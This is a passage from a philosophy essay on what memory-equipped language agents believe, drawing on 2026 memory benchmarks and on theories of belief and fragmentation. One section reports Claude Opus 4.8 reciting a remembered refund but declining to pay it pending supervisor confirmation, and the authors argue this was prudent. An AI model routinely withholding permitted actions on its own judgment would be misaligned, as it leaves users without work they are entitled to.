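Li, Du and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring Case B in *Keep It InMind*. They wrote 125 tasks in which a stored fact about a user should change the answer to a question that doesn't mention it. For instance, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, and macarons contain almond flour, or a cat owner asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece, and many lilies are poisonous to cats. They inserted each fact into the middle of a long chat history and ran 38 more sessions. They then asked one question about the fact itself and one that didn't mention the fact but depended on it.

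The six memory systems tested answered the direct question correctly in 76 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the system and its settings. With the indirect question, the fact reached the model's context in at most 12 per cent of cases, and at most 14.4 per cent of answers took it into account. When the researchers put the fact into the context, the same model took it into account 84 per cent of the time. The model could connect almond flour with the allergy, and the allergy was recorded in the store, but the search rarely retrieved that record for the indirect question.

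More searching didn't solve the problem. One system that could search and read for up to fifteen rounds was among the worst. A search returns text that resembles the query, and no stored fact resembles "What about this user could make lilies dangerous?" The query "Does the user keep a cat?" would work, but an agent would send it only if it had already guessed that a cat might matter. A much cruder design did far better. It kept a single file of at most 200 lines about the user and gave the model the whole file every time, and 68.8 per cent of its answers were right.

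These figures come from tasks that are hard by design, so they don't show how often retrieval fails in general. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their first 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact resembled the question too closely. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compared nine combinations of storage and search on more ordinary questions about long conversations. Retrieval failed on 11 per cent of all questions with the best combination and 46 per cent with the worst, though these failures include cases where the store had too little detail to answer the question.

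Agents also have to act on what they have stored, often after a vague request such as "book that flight". *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could fill in the missing details of such requests from earlier conversations. Agents were scored out of 100, with penalties for both missing and wrong details. They scored 10.0 with no retrieval, 30.7 with the best search method, and 53.8 with the right memories supplied by hand. The models were from 2024, and newer ones would probably make better use of the right memories, but they would still need a search that found them.

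### Stored but out of reach

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish failures of storage from failures of access. On their view, someone can have a belief without being able to access it. Accessibility comes in degrees. Representations can differ in how many systems can access them, how easily any one system can do so, under how many conditions, and how much that access affects behaviour.

The Lisbon note could do badly on all four counts. The scheduling agent might be able to reach it while the catering agent can't. The search might find it only on the third attempt, or only when a request mentions both Lisbon and Friday. Once found, it might affect the agent's replies but not its bookings. In each case the sentence is still in the store, so a representationalist can say that the agent believes the office is closed but has trouble using the belief.

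People have this trouble too. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a driver gets an email saying that a bridge will be out, sets off towards the bridge anyway, and remembers the email only on approaching it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that the driver had the belief and failed to access it. They can say the same of an agent that books a Friday in Lisbon because its search missed the note. (An agent may also book the Friday with the note in its context, but then access isn't the problem.)

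With agents, we can test which kind of failure has occurred. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) first checks whether any trace of a fact is in the store, then whether the important details survive, and then whether the search returned it. In one task, a user mentions in separate conversations that they wear a fedora to look classic, a beanie when it's cold and a bucket hat when it's sunny. Later the user asks which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather. Most systems had stored all the preferences but did not retrieve all of them. Keeping every conversation word for word eliminated summarising errors but made this kind of retrieval harder, because nothing linked the scattered remarks.

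It may seem too generous to call whatever is in the store a belief, since the agent could also learn about the office from the company's website. A distinction the philosopher Robert Audi drew in 1994 helps to separate stored notes from information the agent could look up. A *dispositional belief* is one a person already has and only needs to retrieve. A person with a *disposition to believe* doesn't have the belief yet but would form it on considering the matter. For example, hardly anyone has considered whether the Lisbon office is bigger than a piano, but nearly everyone would immediately agree that it is.

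An agent that could look up the office's opening hours online, but never has, is at most disposed to believe that the office is closed on Fridays. An agent with a note saying so has already taken in the information, so it seems to have a dispositional belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would expect people to be faster in the second case, since activating a stored belief usually takes less time than inferring a new one. A developer can tell the two cases apart in an agent by reading its search log.

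However, this use of Audi's distinction assumes that the store is part of the believer. If the believer is only the model with its current context, the agent forms the belief by reading the note, and until then it is in no better position than it is with the website. The distinction also helps less with the hard version of Case B than with the easy one. When a user asks for next week's plan, the agent neither retrieves the belief nor forms it. We can use Audi's distinction to classify the state the agent would be in if the note were within reach, but not to decide how hard to reach a note can be before the agent lacks the belief.

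### A name slowly forgotten

In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, someone gradually loses the ability to recall and recognise another person's name over a lifetime. At first they might say the name without effort. Later they might need a hint, then only be able to pick the name out of a list, and finally be unable to do even that. There is no moment at which they stop believing that this was the other person's name. Schwitzgebel treats forgetting as a source of in-between cases of believing.

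Some trace of the name may survive in the person's brain to the end. For a dispositionalist, the trace matters only if it affects what the person would do, think or feel. If almost nothing activates it, the person has almost entirely lost the belief.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the example leaves out too much. We would have to test when the person can recall or recognise the name to find out which kinds of access have failed, or whether the name is still stored at all. That is a fair reply about a person, but the agent's case leaves nothing out, since anyone can read the intact note and the score it gets for each request. A representationalist will still say that the agent has a belief it can seldom reach, and a dispositionalist will say that it mostly lacks the belief. So the two theories disagree even when all the facts about storage and access are known.

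A dispositionalist has to decide whether a failed search excuses the agent. An hour-long loss of connection to the store does, just as a blackout would excuse a person. Schwitzgebel judges excuses by how wide a range of situations the failure covers and how much those situations matter. In the worked example, the failure covers every request for a weekly plan, and planning weeks is a large part of the agent's job, so the failure is a standing limit on what the agent is disposed to do rather than an excuse.

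One could object that the search merely masks the agent's disposition, as thick foam masks the fragility of a glass. In support, Li and colleagues found that the model usually gave the right answer once the fact was in its context. But the search is part of the agent, whereas the foam isn't part of the glass. Pasting the Lisbon note into the context is therefore more like telling the agent that the office is closed than like removing an obstacle.

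Tests of the agent's dispositions also need a comparison with how an agent without the note answers the same question. With the simplest embedding-based search that Li and colleagues tried, the stored fact reached the context in 0.8 per cent of cases, yet 9.6 per cent of the answers were right. Presumably the model sometimes warns about almonds whoever is asking. Such a warning is not evidence of a belief about this user's allergy.

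### Access tables

Perhaps it is a mistake to ask whether the agent believes that the office is closed without saying for what purpose. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that to explain what people do, we need to know both what information they possess and under what conditions they can access it. For example, someone asked to name an English word ending in "mt" may be stuck for some time, although they have known the word "dreamt" since childhood. They possess the information for the purpose of reading a novel but not for solving the puzzle.

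Elga and Rayo therefore represent a state of mind with an access table, which pairs each purpose with the information available for it. Part of the scheduling agent's table might look like this. The first and third rows follow from the scores above, and the other two are guesses about what the search would return.

| Task | Information available | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Is Lisbon open on Friday?" | The office is closed on Fridays | Says that it is closed |
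| Find a Friday slot in Lisbon | The office is closed on Fridays | Reports that there is none |
| Plan next week | Offices are usually open on weekdays | May book Lisbon on Friday |
| Order Friday lunch for every office | Offices are usually open on weekdays | Orders lunch for Lisbon |

Elga and Rayo later turn this idea into a theory of decision in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021). In their theory, a single state of mind contains several credence functions, each of which assigns probabilities to propositions and applies under a different choice condition. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility according to the function that applies.

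Suppose that Friday is the only day that suits everyone else. A meeting is worth 10 if the Lisbon office is open and −20 if it is closed, and no meeting is worth 0. When the agent is planning the week, its probability that the office is closed might be 0.05, so a Friday meeting has an expected value of $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-20) = 8.5$, and the agent books it. When a user has just asked about Fridays in Lisbon, the probability might be 0.97. The expected value is then $0.03 \times 10 + 0.97 \times (-20) = -19.1$, and the agent declines. Its preferences and stored notes are the same in both cases.

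Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum complain that this sort of fragmentation is "just a restatement, and not an explanation, of the data". They have a point, because the table shows that the agent will overlook the note when planning but not why. The reason is the note's low score. With the scoring rule, a developer can also predict what will happen with requests that aren't in the table, instead of testing each one, and can see what to change.

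But the fact that the note is stored doesn't explain the bookings either, because it is stored whether the agent books the Friday or declines it. A representationalist therefore also needs the access conditions. Elga and Rayo aim to describe a state of mind fully enough to account for behaviour, and the table does that better than a plain yes or no.

The table also doesn't explain how a mind comes to have such limits. The usual picture is that information is stored in separate compartments. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls this a crude simplification, though he agrees that some failures are failures of access and not of knowledge. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts fragmentation with an approach that explains limited access by how a thinker processes representations. The second approach seems to fit the scheduling agent better, because its notes are all in one list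 and each request retrieves a different handful of them.

Both sides can accept every row of the table, so it doesn't settle the dispute. A representationalist will say it shows when the agent can access one stored belief. A dispositionalist will read it as a list of the agent's dispositions and say that the agent believes the office is closed to the extent that the rows fit the stereotype.

One kind of change to the table does seem to favour the representationalist. Suppose the store didn't contain the note about the board meeting, so the Lisbon note took the third and last place in the context for the weekly plan. If somebody then tells the agent about the board meeting, the new note displaces the Lisbon note, and the agent starts planning Fridays in Lisbon. It would be odd to say that news of a board meeting changed the agent's mind about Lisbon. If a busy person made the same mistake,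 we would say that the closure slipped their mind, which suggests that they still believe it. But if it slipped their mind every week for a year, we would say that they don't really know it.

### A note that no query can reach

Under this scoring rule, some notes can be impossible to retrieve. Suppose the store also contains "The lift in Lisbon was slow on Tuesday", which has an importance of 1 and which the program hasn't retrieved for two months. Its recency and importance both rescale to about 0, so even if a user types the sentence word for word, the note scores only 1.00. The notes about the board, Marta and the weekly plans score at least 1.23 even with zero relevance, and their recency goes back up each time the program retrieves them. As long as these notes stay in use and the context has room for only three, no request will retrieve the note about the lift.

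A dispositionalist will say that this note gives the agent no belief, since it doesn't dispose the agent to do anything a believer would do. The slow lift wouldn't appear in any row of an access table. Most versions of representationalism require a belief to be able to guide action and combine with other beliefs, and a sentence that never reaches the model can do neither.

The note may still have some effects. If it is the oldest in the store, it sets the zero point for rescaling recency, so deleting it could slightly change every other note's score. But any note with the same date would have this effect, whether or not it was about the lift.

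"No query" here means no query to the program as it stands. If a developer made room for thirty notes, a question about the lift might well bring this one up, and it would then be a candidate for belief. Before that change, it could count as a belief only if storage were enough for belief. That view also has trouble with deleted files, whose contents often remain on the disk until the computer writes over them. It is hard to accept that the agent goes on believing its deleted notes until then.

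## What does an agent believe if it recites a note but does not act on it?

In Case C, the scheduling agent tells one user that the Lisbon office is closed on Fridays, then an hour later books a Friday budget review there for someone else. People sometimes act contrary to what they have said, too. Language agents do so often enough that researchers have begun to count the cases.

### Recall tests and action tests

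Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, fed 16 systems the conversation histories of 50 invented users. They picked 20 facts about each user, 1,000 in all, which they call preferences, though some are medical conditions or emotional troubles. They tested each fact in two ways. The Know test is a direct question about the fact, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test is a request that doesn't mention the fact, but whose answer should take it into account. For a user with a pollen allergy, it might be a request for a location and a packing list for a spring picnic.

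Another model, GPT-5, marked the answers. An agent passed the Act test if its answer took the fact into account in a way that the same model's answer without any memory did not. From the two sets of marks, Feng and colleagues calculated a *utilization rate*, the share of correctly remembered facts that an agent also acts on:

$$\text{utilization rate} = \frac{N_{\text{recalled and acted on}}}{N_{\text{recalled and acted on}} + N_{\text{recalled but not acted on}}}$$

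If an agent recalls 900 of 1,000 facts and acts on 300 of those 900, its rate of acting on recalled facts is one third. The rate excludes the 100 facts it couldn't recall.

The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with a user's whole history in its context, acted on only about two thirds of what it recalled. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, acted on 16.3 per cent with the whole history, but on 54.6 per cent when it was instead given a few facts that Mem0 had retrieved from that history. Feng and colleagues suggest that good memory systems present information in a form that the model can more easily act on.

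The results also depended on how the user had revealed the fact. Some users stated it outright, some mentioned it in passing (in an email they wanted polished, say), and some only behaved in ways that implied it. Agents were worst at recalling facts mentioned in passing. They recalled nearly all the facts stated outright, but the gap between recall and action was widest for these facts. GPT-4o recalled 99 per cent of them and acted on 38 per cent of the ones it recalled.

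Agents used facts about health the least and facts about emotional troubles the second least, although they recalled emotional troubles better than any other kind of fact. Feng and colleagues think this is because it takes more knowledge to see what follows from a pollen allergy than from a taste for Italian food.

### How many of these failures are Case C?

Feng and colleagues ran the two tests in separate sessions, so that answering one couldn't prompt the agent on the other. A system that searches its store therefore searches once for each test, and the search for the picnic is more likely to miss the note. A low utilization rate in such a system reflects both notes that the search missed, as in Case B, and notes that the model received but didn't use.

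Four of the 16 systems had no search, because the whole history was in the context for both tests. When one of them recalled a fact and then ignored it, a failed search cannot be the reason. GPT-4o's 38 per cent comes from one of these four, so it is much better evidence that Case C happens than any figure for a system with a search.

For Mem0, Feng and colleagues investigated all 722 cases in which the agent had passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first repeated the Act test with the relevant piece of conversation in the context. This fixed 31 per cent of the cases, which they attribute to failures of retrieval. For the rest, they gave the agent a plain statement of the fact, such as that the user has a pollen allergy. This fixed another 53 per cent, which they call failures of comprehension because the agent had not extracted the fact from the conversation. In the remaining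 16 per cent, the agent failed even with the plain statement.

A stored note is usually a plain statement. So in about 84 per cent of these 722 cases, the agent would have done the right thing with a suitable note in its context, and it failed because it had no such note at the time. Those cases are closer to Case B than to Case C. The agent failed to act on a plain sentence in its context in only about 117 cases.

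The scoring may also exaggerate how often agents fail to act on what they remember. If a model with no memory would have suggested an indoor picnic, an agent that remembers the allergy and makes the same suggestion fails the Act test, because its memory made no visible difference.

### The right value in the context

Ignoring a remembered fact matters more when an agent issues refunds or changes server settings than when it suggests a picnic. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, built a set of tasks called MERIT to test whether agents use remembered facts in such work. In an early session, a user might agree on a partial refund with the agent but tell it not to pay yet. In a later session, the agent has to pay the right amount, which is not in the new request or the company's records. Without a memory, agents scored zero on these tasks. In the hard version, the user changes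 the amount between the two sessions, and the agent has to use the latest one.

The result most relevant to Case C comes from agents that used embedding-based search and ran on GPT-4.1 mini. In 55 hard episodes, the search returned text containing the latest value, and the agent acted on that value in 30 of them.

That looks like an agent ignoring almost half of what it has just read, but there are two reasons for caution. The first is that older values often stood beside the latest one, with no dates to show which was current. The agent sometimes picked the old value, sometimes averaged the two and sometimes asked. If an agent's context lists the refund as both 40 euros and 55 euros, with nothing to choose between them, the agent has no good reason to believe that it is 55. If it then fails to pay 55, it is uncertain about the amount rather than ignoring a fact it can recite.

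The other reason is that the scoring program looked for the exact value in the agent's commands. A human who checked 100 episodes disagreed with the program on seven. In all seven, the agent had used the value but the program had missed it, typically because the agent had written it in another format. The count of 30 out of 55 is therefore probably too low.

Other results in MERIT confirm that old records caused many of the failures. Agents whose memory rewrote its summary after every session, and so tended to keep only the latest value, succeeded on 80 to 100 per cent of hard tasks across three models and three kinds of work. With embedding-based search, success ranged from 30 to 95 per cent. Adding this search to a store that overwrites old facts made results worse, because the search brought back the old values. Mishra and Mishra also planted outdated records in the customer support tasks.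 At the higher of two planting rates, success with the combined memory fell by 25 percentage points, the only statistically significant drop.

The better evidence for Case C comes from tasks with no outdated values, where the agent had to combine several facts. Even with a clean transcript of every earlier session in the context, agents left out at least one fact they needed in up to half of these episodes. They tended to act only on the facts closest to the wording of the task.

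### Newer models

Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, did better in a smaller test on the hard customer support tasks, acting on a value when it was clear and current. It succeeded every time when its memory was a full transcript, a rewritten summary or an overwriting store, and 75 per cent of the time with the embedding-based search.

With the full transcript, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75 per cent of the time, while all three models in the main test had perfect scores. The transcripts show that it quoted the remembered refund but declined to pay it. It pointed out that the record of the change "traces back only to my own confirmation messages", which repeated what the customer had said, and asked for a supervisor to confirm the amount. Mishra and Mishra think this is arguably what a company would want, since a customer who keeps renegotiating a refund over several conversations looks rather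 like a fraudster.

Opus 4.8 recited a value and didn't act on it, but it gave a reason that makes sense of what it did. It seems to have believed that the customer had asked for this amount but doubted that anyone had authorised it. We would think a person who behaved this way was careful, and wouldn't wonder whether they had forgotten the amount. A simple count of agents that recite a value without acting on it would still group Opus 4.8 with those in Case C.

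The gap is still wide in some later tests. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Remember*, had DeepSeek V4 Pro play fictional characters who share a long history with a user. When given the right memories, the model answered 97 per cent of direct questions about them but used them in only 51 per cent of the situations that called for them. It did worst when it had to work out which of a user's known preferences applied at the moment, failing in 28 of 35 such situations.

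Jia and colleagues then tested a system that had to find the memories itself but first ran a small model to work out what the user might need. It used the history appropriately in 59 per cent of situations, more often than the main model did when it received the right memories without this help. In 64 of the 100 failures they inspected, the model that wrote the reply had received the memory.

These tests set a demanding standard, however. A friend who knows about your job interview may have a good reason not to mention it when you say you feel low, and we wouldn't conclude from their silence that they don't believe you have one. The program that judged these replies also agreed with human judges only 80 per cent of the time.

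Poor retrieval remains a problem with newer models. In an example from *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. Four memory systems had stored the objection, but only one showed it to the GPT-5.6-Sol agent before the agent decided whether to send another reminder.

An agent can also act on only half of a note. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a user who dislikes cooking for a date because the preparation and cleaning up are overwhelming. The agent avoids suggesting a home-cooked dinner and offers restaurants, picnics and a relaxed cooking class. It responds to the word "cooking" but not to the user's reason for disliking it. An agent can also make the opposite mistake, so using more of its notes does not always improve its answers. When another user asks for resources on Indian classical music theory, the agent works in that user's old interest in Pacific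 Island rhythms.

### Ben and the closed bridge

Philosophers have long argued about people whose actions don't match what they say. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Ben, who reads an email about a bridge closure and realises at once that he will have to take another route. He still drives towards the closed bridge two mornings running. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and he asks his wife to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes right past the shop.

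Schwitzgebel explains such cases by distinguishing judgment from belief. A judgment is the event of sincerely taking something to be true. Ben makes one when he reads the email and another each time he reaches the bridge. A belief is a lasting pattern of dispositions, which a person usually acquires as soon as they make the judgment. When Schwitzgebel hears that a colleague has taken over as head of department, for example, he at once becomes disposed to take his forms to a different office. But sometimes a person sincerely makes a judgment and many of their dispositions don't change.

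Ben has some of the dispositions of someone who believes the bridge is closed but lacks others, which Schwitzgebel calls *in-between believing*. It isn't quite right to say either that Ben believes it or that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel compares this to asking whether a computer is stable if it crashes only after a print job. The most careful answer is to describe when it crashes.

The agent in Case C fits this account well. Of the seven tests for believing the Lisbon note, it passes the one with a question about Fridays and fails the one with a booking request. Like Ben's judgment, its reply to the first user is a single event, which can't establish a pattern.

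But the agent's reply may be less than a judgment. Ben is completely convinced when he reads the email, but someone can read a sentence aloud from a card without being convinced of it. An agent that finds "The Lisbon office is closed on Fridays" in its context and repeats it may be doing little more than reading aloud. To count the reply as something like a judgment, we would want the agent to put the point in its own words, reject the claim that the office is open on Fridays, and explain what the closure means for someone planning a visit. A capable model can do all this and still book a visit for a Friday an hour later.

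Other philosophers have given more definite answers about similar people. Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose reactions to her students are systematically racist. Aaron Zimmerman thinks people like Juliet believe what they say, and that something less than belief produces the rest of their behaviour. David Hunter thinks they believe what their behaviour reflects and wish they didn't. Tamar Gendler agrees with Zimmerman that they believe what they say, and explains their automatic reactions with a more primitive state she calls an "alief".

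Gendler's proposal is harder to apply to a language agent than to Juliet. It relies on a division between reflective thought and habit, which Schwitzgebel finds artificial even in people. In the scheduling agent, one model uses the same process to write both the answer about Fridays and the command that books a Friday, so nothing marks the answer as the reflective part.

Darrell Rowbottom's suggestion that people like Juliet switch between two beliefs suits agents better. Each request gives the agent a fresh context, and it may believe that the office is closed in one context and not in the next. Schwitzgebel objects that this view does not settle what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. The same objection applies to the agent between requests, when a company may well want to know what the agent believes about Lisbon.

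### Can a belief be in the context and still out of reach?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute Ben's mistake to a failure of access, and they treat Juliet similarly. On their view, she has egalitarian beliefs in one fragment of her mind, which her speech and conscious planning draw on, and racist beliefs in another, which produce her less deliberate behaviour. Schwitzgebel asks whether saying that she believes both adds anything but confusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that it describes how her mind is organised.

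Failed access explains Case C well if the agent's search found the note when it answered the question but missed it when it made the booking. It is less clear what failed access would mean if the note was in the context both times, because the sentence had already reached the part of the system that chooses the action.

A representationalist could answer that access can also fail inside the model. To use a sentence in its context, a model has to carry information from that sentence forward to the point where it writes the booking, and it may fail to do so. Researchers who can examine the model's internal states could in principle check whether this happened. If no information about the closure was active when the model chose Friday, the model failed to access the belief even though the search had retrieved the note. If that information was active and the model chose Friday anyway, failed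 access can't be the explanation.

Representationalists would then have to consider whether the note plays enough of the belief role, since it causes the right answers but not the right bookings. Schwitzgebel points out that a representation may play only part of that role. He thinks talk of belief boxes hides this, because a sentence is either in a box or not. A representationalist who accepts the point will also call this an in-between case, and will disagree with Schwitzgebel only about whether the stored sentence or the whole agent is in between.

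Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would give up some of our ordinary judgments to keep a definite answer. They concede that any scientifically respectable form of their theory "makes a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what. Giving up those intuitions is reasonable if psychology eventually identifies a single state behind human belief. There is less reason to do so for language agents, because their designers keep changing how notes, searches and models work together, and it isn't clear that all these agents will share a single state.

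### If saying yes were enough

Some theories would settle Case C in the agent's favour. Schwitzgebel mentions that Rudolf Carnap, Wilfrid Sellars and Ronald de Sousa were all tempted by the idea that to believe something is just to be disposed to affirm it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a precise version for language models, which also measures how strong a belief is. They ask the model "Is it the case that P?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to yes, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". They call this total $as(P)$. The corresponding total for replies that amount to no is $ds(P)$. The model's credence in P, the strength of its belief, is

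$$cr(P) = \frac{as(P)}{as(P) + ds(P)}.$$

Dividing by the sum excludes replies that avoid the question. Suppose that, with the Lisbon note in its context, the scheduling agent's model assigns probability 0.72 to replies that agree the office is closed on Fridays, 0.03 to replies that deny it, and 0.25 to replies that do neither, such as an offer to check. Its credence that the office is closed on Fridays is then $0.72/(0.72 + 0.03) = 0.96$.

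Now compare this with the booking. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a Friday meeting is worth 10 to the agent if the office is open and −20 if it is closed, while no meeting is worth 0. If $p$ is the agent's credence that the office is closed, booking has a positive expected value only if

$$10(1-p) - 20p > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p < \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

An agent with a credence of 0.96 would expect to lose 18.8 by booking. If this agent books anyway, and its aims are as described, its action fits a credence below one third, even though its answer fits 0.96. We can call either number its strength of belief, but we can't predict its bookings from the one based on assent.

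Hofweber and colleagues say their account covers only "revealed belief", the belief a model shows when it answers questions, and that it would fail for a model that had learned to lie. The agent in Case C presents a similar problem, even though it gives the right answer when asked and nothing suggests it is concealing a different one.

They also set a condition unrelated to assent, which is that an inner state counts as a belief only if its function is to be true, not merely to help predict text. They argue that training on human feedback can give a model's states this function if the feedback rewards truthful answers. But a state can have the function of making answers true and still have little influence on which day the agent books.

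In-between believing also differs from having a credence between 0 and 1. Someone who gives rain a 60 per cent chance may act on that estimate consistently, taking a light coat and leaving the umbrella. Juliet, by contrast, would bet at long odds on racial equality. Schwitzgebel argues that her dispositions are divided even though her confidence is high, and the same seems true of an agent that has an assent-based credence of 0.96 but still books Fridays.

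### Belief as a profile

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) suggests replacing the belief box with several scales, which might include how far a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other information, and how much emotion accompanies it. One of its examples is Capgras delusion, in which patients insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative. They hold this firmly but do not work out who made the switch or why. The philosopher Andy Egan has argued that such delusions are halfway between belief and imagination.

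On this approach, the scheduling agent's state might score high on recall and responding to corrections but low on guiding bookings. This profile is more informative than "in between", and it lets us compare agents with people without first deciding whether they share a single thing called belief. We still have to judge which scales matter. Most companies would prefer an agent with a very different profile, one that never books a Friday in Lisbon but would fail a question about the city.

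The utilization rate is an average over many facts, so it can't be read directly as a score on one of these scales. A rate of two thirds could mean that an agent always acts on two thirds of the facts it recalls and never on the rest, in which case it might fully believe some of them and not believe the others. Or it could mean that the agent acts on each fact about two times in three, which would make it an in-between believer about all of them. Feng and colleagues gave each fact one Act test for each way of revealing it, so we can't tell from their figures which is the case. Finding out would require testing each fact with many different requests.

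### A lapse or a missing belief?

Suppose the agent has just booked the Friday with the note in its context. We want to know whether it believes the office is closed but made a mistake, or doesn't really believe the office is closed.

One way to test whether the agent relies on the note is to change it. If the developer replaces "Fridays" with "Thursdays" and reruns the same requests, an agent that relies on the note should start avoiding Thursdays, at least most of the time. If its bookings don't change at all, the note doesn't affect them, and the agent's supposed belief consists only of its correct answers about opening hours. The Act test's comparison with a memoryless model and MERIT's zero score without memory serve the same purpose.

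A hint can also help, provided it doesn't give the fact away. Ben only needs to see the bridge. A similar hint for the agent might be "Please check that date before you confirm it." If the agent then cancels the booking because the office is closed, it had the information it needed but had failed to use it. The question "Isn't Lisbon closed on Fridays?" would reveal too much, because an agent that had never seen the note might cancel as well.

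The agent may also lack some other information. Someone who believes that the office is closed on Fridays will still book the 11th if they think the 11th is a Thursday. If an agent recommends macarons to a user with a nut allergy, as in the test by Li and colleagues, it makes sense to ask it separately what macarons contain. An agent that doesn't know they contain nuts may still fully believe that the user has the allergy.

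An agent may also have a reason not to act on a note, as Opus 4.8 had for not paying the refund, and in that case its inaction doesn't count against its believing the note.

If none of this accounts for the booking, the answer depends on how often such bookings happen and over what range of tasks. If the agent books a Friday once but correctly avoids it fifty times, the booking is a lapse. If it books Fridays whenever a request doesn't mention opening hours, it is better to say that the agent can report the closure but mostly doesn't act on it.

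The agent might even *know* the office is closed without fully believing it. Schwitzgebel rejects the usual view, stated by Hofweber and colleagues, that to know something is to believe it. He suggests that knowledge may be more like a capacity and belief more like a tendency. Ben can naturally say afterwards both "I knew the bridge was closed" and "I forgot the bridge was closed". An agent that gives the right answer whenever someone asks has the capacity, regardless of what it books.

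### Ignorant, forgetful or negligent?

Feng and colleagues illustrate their problem with a dangerous mistake. A user asks an agent to polish an email that mentions a peanut allergy, and the agent's memory system stores the allergy. In a later session, the user asks for a Thai dish recommendation, and the agent suggests pad thai topped with crushed peanuts.

Suppose a guest told a human host about the allergy, and the host repeated it back correctly but served the same dish a week later. The host couldn't truthfully say "I didn't know". The agent couldn't either, if it would have named the allergy when asked. It might truthfully have said that if it hadn't known the dish contains peanuts, but it mentioned the peanuts itself.

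If the agent fully believed the user was allergic, on the other hand, its advice is hard to explain. Someone who firmly held that belief, knew the dish contained peanuts and recommended it anyway would have to not care what happened to the user, or want to cause harm. Nothing in the example suggests this. The agent probably wasn't callous, but it probably wasn't uninformed either, as a flat denial that it had the belief would suggest.

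"The agent forgot" is a fair description if the search missed the note, because the information was in the store but didn't come up when it was needed. If the note was in the context, "the agent was inattentive" is a better description, as it would be for a host who serves peanuts while holding a card that says "peanut allergy."

Forgetting and inattention don't always excuse people. We call people negligent when they could and should have taken more care. The agent could have taken more care if it was able to search its memory for allergies before recommending food. We can expect anyone who recommends food to strangers to think of allergies. But the agent is blameworthy for not checking only if it can have duties, and we can't settle that with a theory of belief.

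The developer certainly can have duties. Developers can keep allergies permanently in the context instead of leaving them to a search, and they can test whether an agent acts on an allergy as well as whether it can name one. Testing the agent's actions matters because, as Li and colleagues observe, users check an agent's memory by asking what it remembers, a question agents answer well. A user who hears the right answer will tend to trust the agent and has no reason to mention the allergy again. If the agent had answered that it had no record of an allergy, the user would probably have mentioned it before asking about dinner.

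## What does an agent believe when its notes conflict with each other or with its training?

In Case D, the note "The Lisbon office is closed on Fridays" conflicts with either another note or something the model learned in training. A false note can also conflict with what the agent observes as it works.

### Two timetables in one store

Suppose one colleague tells the scheduling agent in March that the Lisbon office is closed on Fridays, and another tells it in June that the office is open Monday to Friday. Some memory stores replace the March note with the June note. Others keep both, and the agent's answer then depends on which note the search returns.

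When a memory store overwrites old notes, both theories can describe the result as a change of mind. But the agent can no longer explain why it booked no Friday meetings in April, and it has lost the evidence it would need if the June message was a mistake. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, point out that such a store can also flip back and forth. In their example, an agent notes that an online service has failed after some timeouts. A later success may replace that note with one that the service is working, until the next timeout reverses it. Neither note allows for a service that works but is sometimes busy.

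An accumulating store keeps the evidence but may return the wrong piece, as happened with MERIT's outdated refunds. Dating the notes helps, because the office may have been closed on Fridays in March and open on Fridays in June. An agent that takes the dates into account has one belief about March and another about June, and they don't conflict. Liao and colleagues' system, BeliefMem, keeps the old version of a changed conclusion with its original timestamp, but its search favours the newer version.

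Some contradictions need three notes:

- "The Lisbon office is closed on Fridays."
- "The Lisbon office is open on the 11th."
- "The 11th is a Friday."

Any two of these notes can be true together, but not all three, so a program that compares notes in pairs won't detect the conflict. BeliefMem would probably miss it as well, since it looks for different conclusions about the same attribute, and these notes concern three different ones.

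### Lewis and Nassau Street

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis describes a similar muddle of his own. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He believed each of these things but not all three together. He explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations. The street's direction belonged to one fragment and the railway's to another, while the belief that they were parallel belonged to both. Once he put the fragments together, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

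In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so if people believed whatever followed from their beliefs taken together, contradictory beliefs about one street would commit them to believing that the moon is made of cheese. Some logicians responded by weakening the rules of inference, but Lewis preferred to keep the rules within each fragment and avoid reasoning from a mixture of fragments. For him, a sentence is true according to a body of information if it is true according to at least one fragment. P and not-P can then both be true according to someone's beliefs, although the conjunction "P and not-P" is not.

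He meant this to cover data banks and encyclopedias as well as minds, and it fits the scheduling agent fairly well. A request for a Friday slot may bring up the note about Fridays, and a question about the 11th may bring up the note about that date. When the store is large, the model never receives all the notes at once.

But a search selects notes afresh for each request, and it may eventually return all three together. Fragmentation can't explain what the agent does then, because the notes are no longer separated. If the model notices the conflict, asks a colleague and corrects the store, it has done what Lewis did about Nassau Street. If it picks a note without comment, we learn which note it relied on for that request, but we still can't tell what it will do when the conflict comes up again.

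### Can the agent believe both?

Suppose neither timetable has a date. The search returns the March note when the agent is scheduling meetings and the June note when it is scheduling deliveries, so the agent declines Friday meetings in Lisbon but sends couriers there on Fridays.

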